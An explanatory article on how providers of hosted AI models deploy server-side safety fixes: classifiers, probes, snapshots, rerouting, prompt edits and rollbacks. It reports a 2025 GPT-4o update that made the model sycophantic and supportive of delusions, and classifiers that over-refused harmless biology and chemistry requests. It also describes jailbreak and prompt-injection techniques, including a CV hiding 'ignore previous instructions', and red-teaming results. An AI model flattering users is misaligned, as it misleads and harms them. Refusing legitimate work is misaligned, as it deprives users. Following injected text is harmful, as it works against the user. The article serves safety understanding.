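# How providers deploy safety fixes to hosted AI models without action by users or integrators

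## What a hosted model is and where a fix can be applied

A hosted AI model runs on servers belonging to its provider (the company that developed it) or to a cloud platform such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. People use it over a network and never hold a copy. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude models work this way. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights (the numbers that training produced), so anyone can run the model on their own machines and keep running it whatever the developer does later.

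Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the provider or platform controls, so that company can fix some flaws for everyone at once, which is called a server-side fix. For example, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI fixed a small bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images on 13 March 2026 and told developers they did not need to do anything. An opt-in mitigation, by contrast, has no effect until a user, or a business building on the model, turns it on or writes code for it. Whether a flaw needs a server-side fix or an opt-in mitigation depends mostly on where in a request's path the fix has to be applied.

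### The path of a request

Suppose a recruiter uses a hiring tool to check whether a candidate's CV meets a job's requirements. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The tool's maker is an integrator, a business that builds a product on someone else's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

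When the recruiter uploads the CV, the integrator's code assembles a request. The request starts with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's text. Here, it might tell the model to score CVs against a list of criteria. The code then adds the CV, names the model that should answer and lists any tools the model may use. The integrator writes the code and the system prompt, so a provider that spots a mistake in them can do little more than send advice. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, the provider also makes the application, so it can rewrite the system prompt itself.

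The request then travels to the provider's API or to a cloud platform. Amazon's customers can call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, using Amazon's network addresses and a model name specific to Bedrock, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. AWS's *Available models* describes a different arrangement, which gives Amazon customers the same Claude models under the same names as on Anthropic's own API. A platform can also do part of the safety work. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft employees review some of the content that automated systems have flagged, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. When a platform runs such checks, the provider cannot be said to control them alone.

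When the request reaches the servers, the provider checks whose key came with it, which models that customer may use, and how many requests the customer has sent in the last minute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit for that model of 5,000 requests a minute in the lowest customer tier and 15,000 in the highest. The provider can change these permissions and limits without asking anyone. However, the account belongs to the integrator, so the provider cannot use it to identify the recruiter. OpenAI therefore lets integrators attach a "safety identifier", a code for the individual end user, to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifier but does not require it. If an integrator has not added it and OpenAI's systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity above a set threshold, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the models concerned, whereas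 with the identifier it could suspend only the user responsible.

A safety classifier flags harmful requests (an input classifier) or harmful answers (an output classifier). It can be a smaller model or a detector that reads the main model's internal activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk, and if a user may be breaking its policies, it can hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If a check fails, the request stops and no text appears. An organisation whose traffic repeatedly reaches the high-risk threshold gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI runs all of this on its side, and the integrator only has to handle the errors.

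The model sits between the classifiers. Its weights determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling step picks one. This process repeats until the answer is complete. Only the provider can retrain the weights. Providers usually work on the weights and the classifiers together. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to respect security boundaries and resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, and also deployed automated checks meant to block harmful responses.

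The answer may include a request to use a tool. OpenAI runs some tools on its own machines, including web search and a hosted shell in which the model can execute commands. It can restrict those tools centrally, for instance by cutting off their network access. Integrators run other tools themselves. The model outputs a request such as "move this candidate to the interview stage", and the integrator's code determines whether to carry it out. A server-side fix can't change that code, nor can it change how the application handles the answer once it arrives, whether by showing it to the recruiter or by acting on it without showing it to anyone.

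### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

The provider controls the weights, but whether new weights automatically reach a user depends on how the integrator names the model it wants.

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the most recent dated version of that model. Pinning means writing a snapshot's identifier into an application, so that the model stays the same when the alias moves. A hiring tool that requests `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that its undated names from the 4.6 generation onwards, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, are also snapshots, so a name without a date is not always an alias.

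Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier, and to give any updated version a new one. It makes no such promise about the software around the model. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change while an application stays pinned to the same identifier, and Anthropic warns that these updates occasionally alter the model's observable behaviour in minor ways. A repaired classifier can therefore protect a pinned application on the day the provider installs it, while repaired weights protect it only after the integrator changes the identifier in the code. The provider controls both the weights and the classifiers, but this difference in how their fixes reach applications is probably the most consequential one in the whole deployment path.

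In 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* stated that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. This does not establish whether each platform places the same checks around the model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two attacks recur throughout the subject, and they enter the path at different points.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is normally the user. For example, if a model refuses to write working malware, the user might split the task into harmless-looking steps and get the parts one at a time. The Frontier Model Forum lists this decomposition among the known ways around refusal training, along with rephrasing a request or embedding it in another context. Because a jailbreak enters at the start of the request path, each of the provider's layers has some chance of stopping it.

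In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material a model reads make it act against the user it works for. In David C's example, a candidate puts hidden text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and sees nothing odd. The provider's servers receive the system prompt and the CV in one request, but it is the integrator who knows which part came from a stranger and what actions the model's answer can trigger. A provider can train its model to be less likely to follow such text. If the tool that moves candidates to interview runs in the integrator's code, only the integrator can remove the model's access to it.

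### Behavioural faults and software bugs

Both attacks exploit faults in model behaviour, which differ from ordinary software bugs in how completely they can be repaired. David C contrasts them with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Parameterised queries fix this completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command.

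Developers cannot make the same change in a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, from which it predicts the next. They can train the model to prioritise instructions, mark untrusted passages or run a detector over them, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He concludes that, with current language models, prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. He most trusts deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds.

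A repair to behaviour, then, is a change in probabilities. Some invented numbers show what follows. Say a jailbreak succeeds on one attempt in ten, and retraining cuts that to one in a thousand. Somebody who tries ten times used to get through at least once with a probability of about 65%, and now does so with a probability of about 1%. Somebody who tries a thousand times still gets through with probability

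1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which understates the attacker's chances because real attackers learn from their failures. It also shows why providers combine training and classifiers, which lower the chance that each attempt succeeds, with rate limits and account suspensions, which lower the number of attempts.

Behavioural repairs have side effects too. The Forum notes that developers can keep patching new jailbreaks, but that these patches can make a model so cautious that it declines, for example, legitimate medical questions. The Forum also says that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only a few dozen, can undo this safety training.

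Software bugs can still cause harm. David C points out that SQL injection, known since the 1990s, peaked around 2010 because few of the websites that had come to depend on databases had put in the protection. That protection was a complete fix, but each site had to adopt it separately. The provider of a hosted model can deliver a repair very quickly to everyone within its reach, but the repair will be partial if the fault is behavioural. Only a software bug on the provider's own servers, like the one in GPT-5.4's image processing, can be repaired both completely and immediately.

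### The deployment corrections taxonomy

The fullest early catalogue of what a provider can do after release comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They had catastrophic risks in mind, such as help with designing a pathogen, and they limited the paper to models whose access the developer or another upstream party still controls. Their measures fall into five categories:

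- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups. They also include the reverse, a list of approved customers who keep access when everyone else loses it.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, the number of calls the model can make to outside software, the number of end users or the number of applications on top of the model.
- Capability or feature restrictions include a shorter context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), forced session resets, limits on customers' fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), output filters, attempts to remove a dangerous capability, and limits on how independently the model acts or how many users one running copy deals with.
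- Use-case restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications, replace a general model with narrower ones or limit the tools the model can use.
- Shutdown ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting the power, destroying the model and its data, or barring its return until an independent review has approved it.

The paper's table lists twenty separate measures, and most of them limit people's use of the model. Output filtering and capability removal come closest to repair in the everyday sense. But training does not always remove a capability. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards the answers people prefer, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without deleting its ability to produce them. The table does not include rewriting a system prompt, and the paper covers input checks elsewhere, as a form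 of monitoring.

The paper also distinguishes containment from remediation. If a user is working with the model on a dangerous pathogen, disabling the account contains the incident at once. Remediation means changing the model so that nobody can get the same help, which takes time, experiments and tests to check that the change has not caused new problems. If the user has already circulated the pathogen's design, containment has failed, and a change on the servers can only prevent the next incident.

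Some of the categories are less central than they look. A ban on high-stakes applications, for example, is a rule that integrators have to follow, and a provider can enforce it only if it knows who its customers are and what they are building. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that the users of downstream applications might also be hard to identify. OpenAI's safety identifier addresses that problem, but only for integrators who send it. O'Brien and colleagues also urged developers to bind any partner company holding a copy of the weights to the developer's decisions, since a measure on the developer's servers would not otherwise affect the partner's copy.

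Whether the recruiter's hiring tool benefits from a fix therefore depends on a different party at each layer:

| Layer | Who must act for a fix to take effect | What the integrator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Account permissions and rate limits | Provider, or cloud platform for its own customers | Nothing, except send identifiers if single users are to be blocked |
| Input and output classifiers | Whichever company runs the checks | Nothing |
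| Model weights | Provider, by releasing a new snapshot | Nothing if the application uses an alias that moves; change the model name if it is pinned |
| System prompt | Provider in its own products, integrator in the hiring tool | Rewrite it |
| Tools on the provider's servers | Provider | Usually nothing |
| Tools and code in the application | Integrator | Change and redeploy the code |

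## Replacing the safety classifiers around a model

A repaired safety classifier takes effect at once, even in applications pinned to one model version. Classifiers are also much quicker to rebuild than the models they protect, so a provider that learns of a new jailbreak may be able to block it with a classifier long before it could train the weakness out of the model.

### Why a classifier is quicker to change

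Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so a deployed model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). A separate classifier can be far smaller. The Chinese security company Sangfor, for example, sells a guardrail (a classifier that screens requests and answers) with 1.7 billion parameters. Training a new version takes about six hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

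Replacing a classifier also requires less testing than retraining the model, because a classifier performs only one task. The provider mainly has to check how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones the classifier flags. Retraining can have side effects, so the provider has to test the model's other abilities again.

In preliminary experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic fine-tuned the model on successful attacks, but what it learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from text to code. They also built classifiers, which required no change to the model's own fine-tuning. When they noticed weaknesses during development, they could adapt the classifiers quickly without collecting new data by hand.

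This speed matters because classifiers go out of date. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining a detector every week, using its own verdicts on new requests as labels, cut misses from 4% to 0.3% while it flagged one harmless request in a thousand. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or design prompts to evade it. A fixed classifier would probably become less accurate faster against attackers who did.

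### The update cycle

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of how a provider builds and updates this layer.

The cycle starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should allow and block. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed categories keep the classifier from blocking everything that sounds like chemistry. If a new threat appears, the provider can add a category and generate new training data from the updated rules.

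**Synthetic data.** A "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests, writes requests in each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The developers then multiply the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the system prompt and applying known jailbreak techniques. An automated attacker adds new attempts based on descriptions of old ones. Sharma and colleagues also included a large pool of harmless material, which they collected from outside contractors, not users' conversations.

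Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers. The answer classifier has a harder task, because users see an answer as the model writes it and the provider cannot take back text they have already seen. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as that estimate passes a threshold.

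During training, a loss function penalises the gap at each token between the classifier's estimate and the correct label for the whole answer. At first, the estimate is the score at the current token. It gradually becomes the highest score so far, because in use a single high score ends the answer.

A classifier outputs a number, and the provider sets the threshold at which the system blocks content. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

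These limits have to be strict because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful and that a classifier catches 95 of them. If it flags 0.38% of the harmless requests, it blocks about 3,800 of them. At 0.05%, it blocks about 500, which is still about five harmless requests for every harmful one. The two percentages come from Anthropic's systems, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. A provider may accept this for a severe risk. It may even add a safety margin by deliberately blocking content that is probably harmless because it closely resembles harmful content.

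In a **shadow deployment**, the new classifier scores live traffic and the provider records what it would have blocked, but users' requests go through as before. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at Anthropic on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The provider can use the results to estimate how many ordinary users the classifier will disturb. It can't reliably count missed attacks this way, because nobody reads all the traffic the classifier lets pass, so it also needs red-teamers, people who attack the system on its behalf. If a working jailbreak is already circulating, the provider may need to release a fix after a trial shorter than a month.

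**Release.** The provider then lets the classifier's verdicts take effect. Even a perfect classifier fails if the software around it doesn't act on its output. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a software bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it appear that one participant had broken the system completely. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs and recommend testing the system end to end.

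### The 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. A non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one or two would be little help.

Their best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An estimated 183 people took an active part, and participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype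 also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which the researchers call impractical.

They then built a more practical system that needed less computation, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, an expanded list of allowed content and new thresholds. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The system covered only chemical weapons, and the attacks on it were automated. About 86% of them succeeded against the model alone, compared with under 5% against the model with classifiers. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the earlier system, which refused nearly half of all requests, so they don't establish that the later one was equally strong.

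Some later attacks on the first generation succeeded. In *next generation constitutional classifiers*, its January 2026 summary of the successor, Anthropic reports one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues found more when they tested their own implementation of the 2025 design.

### Reading the answer together with the request

The 2025 design checked requests and answers separately, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful question across material that looks harmless and has the model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in code, for example by giving dangerous substances innocent names. A classifier that checks the answer without the request may then classify it as harmless.

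Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

The solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the answer as it appears, in the context of the request. The existing input classifier worked well in this role, so it needed no new training method. But it was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on answers as well as requests increased the computation the safeguards required by about 50%.

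To compare the designs, the researchers gave red-teamers access to each guarded model and eight CBRN questions, and offered maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. For each question, a language model wrote a marking scheme based on answers from a model without safeguards. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer earned at least half as many marks as an unguarded answer. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

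Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, a bit less than half as many per query. Four of the attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

Fifteen vulnerabilities are a small sample for comparing the two designs. If both had been equally easy to break, and each query had been an independent attempt, the exchange classifier would still have done at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The classifiers also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference. The better reason to believe the improvement is real is that the exchange classifier closes a gap whose cause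 the researchers understood.

### The two-stage cascade

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues screen every exchange with a lightweight classifier. It passes anything suspicious to a more compute-intensive classifier, which decides whether to block the exchange. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not by itself lead to a refusal, so the first stage can be oversensitive.

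In their system, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1 unit, the cascade costs

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.433 units,

and the first stage's share of that is 0.333 / 0.433, or about 77%. The cheap classifier accounts for most of the bill because it runs on everything. It also follows that a provider can afford to be generous about what it passes on. Doubling the share to 20% would raise the total cost by only 23%.

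The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, because the updated second-stage classifier by itself used three times less compute than its predecessor.

In a cascade, the second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses, so the authors set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and none of these attacks worked on all eight questions. But the authors note that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme tests a system only against the people who sign up, and more skilled or better-equipped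 attackers may get further.

### Linear probes

The first stage accounted for 77% of the compute, so the obvious next step was to make that stage use almost no compute. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to compute its next token. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes those numbers as input. It needs little extra compute because the guarded model has already computed the activations.

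At token t, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

p = σ(z_t), where z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the activations from all the layers, joined into one list. W is a list of trained weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, z_t, which σ converts into a probability.

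A single odd token could produce a high score and stop a harmless answer, so during training Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

Averaging limits the effect of an isolated spike, while consistently harmful text still raises the average. The live system instead uses an exponential moving average, which gradually gives older tokens less weight. This serves the same purpose and requires the server to store only one number between tokens.

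They also had to account for each training label covering a whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns to weapons, a probe trained with an ordinary loss function would learn to score the shared opening at about 50%, because half of its examples are labeled "harmful". So they weighted each token's loss in proportion to exp(z̄_t). Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless then hardly count, and it can give the opening a low score with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

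The paper estimates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted score, 55% from the probe and 45% from the Haiku classifier, to block or allow each of those exchanges.

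If the probe uses almost no computation, the earlier calculation gives a total of about 0.055 units instead of 0.433, which is close to the reported eightfold saving. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

Probes lack some of the independence from the model that makes classifiers easy to replace. The probe in the final system reads activations from only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a provider would presumably have to train and test a new probe for each new snapshot. This should not take long, since the authors call probe training extremely efficient.

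### Results for the final system

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues compare their four systems as follows, with the cost of the 2025 design set at 100:

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
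|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The evidence also suggests that robustness improved, but it is based on a single vulnerability. In addition, four of the eight questions were replaced and the bounties were changed before the cascade and the final system were tested, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

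Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 0.38% from the 2025 research paper. The version of that design in the table refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% is also a flag rate, which covers everything the system would have blocked in the shadow deployment, including any harmful requests. Flagged harmless requests could therefore make up less than 0.05% of traffic, but the paper does not separate them from harmful ones.

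### Retraining on a few examples

All of these systems are meant to withstand attacks that their developers have not yet seen. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a more modest plan, which is to accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, spot them quickly and then block everything similar. Several of the researchers were at Anthropic, and some later worked on the Constitutional Classifiers.

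The researchers collected six known jailbreak strategies, such as steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic or putting the request into a cipher. They tested these on three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the same input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2. They gave each defence a few successful attacks from each strategy to learn from, in some tests only one. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defence learned from those as well.

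The researchers compared five defences. Fine-tuning the input classifier on the enlarged set of attacks and on harmless requests worked best. The others were text-matching patterns, a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, a guard that received similar past attacks as examples, and a protective instruction at the end of the user's prompt.

With one example of each strategy, fine-tuning cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of altered versions that the defence had not seen, such as ones using a different cipher, more than 15-fold. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the generated variations and about 1.3% of the time with the full number of them.

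All five defences increased refusals of harmless WildChat requests. Fine-tuning added the fewest, and the researchers judged the increases acceptable. But the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning did well partly because the classifier had adapted to that collection. Results could be less favourable on a provider's own traffic.

The plan also depends on the provider recognising a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, which Peng and colleagues assumed was possible. They point out that this helps little if a single answer can cause great harm, and works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the provider may then step in partway through. They did not let the attackers in their tests study the updated classifier and try again, as real attackers would.

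Ming and colleagues have since tested a similar approach in a commercial product. From April to June 2026, Sangfor used an automated system to update its guardrail whenever a new kind of harmful request got through. Staff spent about two hours confirming each threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then produced about 4,000 training examples in roughly five hours. Checking and selecting these took another three hours, and training took six. The whole process took 16 hours, or 24 if the new version needed a corrective round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual method.

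Sangfor scored each new version by F1, a measure that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. A version qualified for release if it scored at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Sangfor trained each version from the same base model on all the data so far, so it could discard a bad version and keep the one already in service.

In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. The updates reduced both missed harmful requests and false alarms. The old guardrail caught only 43% of harmful requests for help with gambling, and the updated one caught 99%. The old version caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. The update cut that false alarm rate to under 2%.

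The vendor produced these figures itself, mostly from its own customers' traffic. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of attacks that the team had reproduced from other researchers' publications, so what it learned applies beyond that traffic. However, it handles only single requests or single exchanges and does not cover attacks that build up over a long conversation.

Ming and colleagues also kept a person at the start of the process, because an attacker could otherwise corrupt the system's training by feeding it misleading examples. Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining worked without this check, but nobody was trying to poison the data in their study. They warn that a classifier that learns from its own verdicts fails on completely new attacks because it labels them harmless.

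*GuardrailAgent* (2026) avoids retraining altogether. It keeps collections of known jailbreaks and updates them automatically from popular public datasets, for example every week or month. This saves time, but those datasets would never include an attack that its inventor keeps private.

### Loosening a safeguard: the biology update of August 2026

Providers can use the same cycle to make a classifier less strict. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and it had not yet built a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous biology questions from the rest. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Whenever the classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to a less capable fallback model, Claude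 Opus 5. Anthropic expected this to frustrate people with legitimate questions.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* a replacement classifier that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Someone who asks Fable 5 to explain a blood test should now usually get an answer from Fable 5 itself. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because they could be used for either medicine or weapons.

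Anthropic presents the update as a smaller safety margin combined with a more accurate classifier. If a provider only raises the threshold of an existing classifier, fewer harmless requests trigger it, but some harmful ones that scored just above the old threshold may now get through. A classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce false positives without missing more attacks. An 85% fall in fallbacks could result from either change or any mix of the two.

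Distinguishing them would require knowing the share of harmful requests that each version misses, which Anthropic does not report. The company says only that it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. It also gives no red-teaming results for the new version, such as how many hours people spent attacking it or whether they found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic may well have run those tests, since it published such figures for Constitutional Classifiers++ seven months earlier. Outsiders can see how much more convenient the update made Fable 5, but without figures for the new version they cannot judge whether it also made the model easier to misuse.

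## Changing the model, its instructions, its routing or its users' access

Classifiers work best against requests that are clearly harmful. They are little use when a model's ordinary answers are slightly wrong. If a model flatters everyone, for instance, a classifier would have to block a large share of everything it writes. The provider then has to change something else, and it has seven main options, here in rough order of speed:

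| Measure | What the provider changes | How soon it can take effect | How the provider reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | The standing instructions in its own products | Within hours | Restores the old text |
| Rerouting | Which model answers certain requests | At once, if the detector and the second model are already running | Removes the rule or clears the account |
| Switching off a feature | What the model can do, such as browse the web | At once, if the feature has its own switch | Switches it on again |
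| Restricting accounts | Who can use the model, and under what conditions | At once if automatic, later if staff review each case | Restores access after a set period or an appeal |
| Rollback | Which version answers everyone | About a day in the best-documented case | Releases a repaired update |
| Retraining | The weights | After training, testing and release | Rolls back to the earlier weights |
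| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Quickly | Returns the model to service |

A provider can sometimes withdraw a model as quickly as it can switch off a feature, but withdrawal comes last because it also takes the model away from everyone using it harmlessly.

### Editing the system prompt

In April 2025, OpenAI used a prompt edit and a rollback within a day of each other, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions.

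OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt late that night and began returning all users to the previous version on Monday 28 April. OpenAI thus took about three days to notice the fault, and applied the first mitigation the same day.

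A prompt edit is quick because the provider changes only the instructions given to the model with each new request. The weights stay the same, so no training is needed. But the edit leaves the cause of the problem in place. GPT-4o's training had made flattery more likely, and the new instructions could only counteract that tendency. OpenAI says the edit mitigated "much of the negative impact", but gives no measurements. It still went ahead with the rollback.

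A system prompt edit also reaches only the provider's own products, because integrators write their own system prompts. The provider's prompt applies to every conversation in the product, so a hastily written sentence could change answers that were already fine. Staff can easily restore the old text if someone notices the problem.

### Sending requests to another model

Rerouting sends requests flagged by a detector to a different model and leaves the first model unchanged. Anthropic's fallback from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 for biology questions works this way. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement for cybersecurity in Codex, its coding agent.

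GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Misuse is hard to distinguish from legitimate work because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. For example, a security tester scanning her employer's network for weaknesses may send the same commands as someone scanning a stranger's.

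OpenAI therefore gave legitimate users a way to regain access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme through which individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a whole team. This was particularly important at first because OpenAI applied many of the checks to whole accounts, so a flagged developer could lose the newer model for unrelated work too. The company said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

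Users could not always tell when OpenAI had switched them to another model. At launch, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add one to its other clients within days. On 12 February 2026, a paying user who found Codex slower and different posted a log in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the discussion site Hacker News. The log showed that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, which the user had expected. This is one person's report, and the log doesn't record why the model changed, so it can't establish that OpenAI had flagged the user by mistake.

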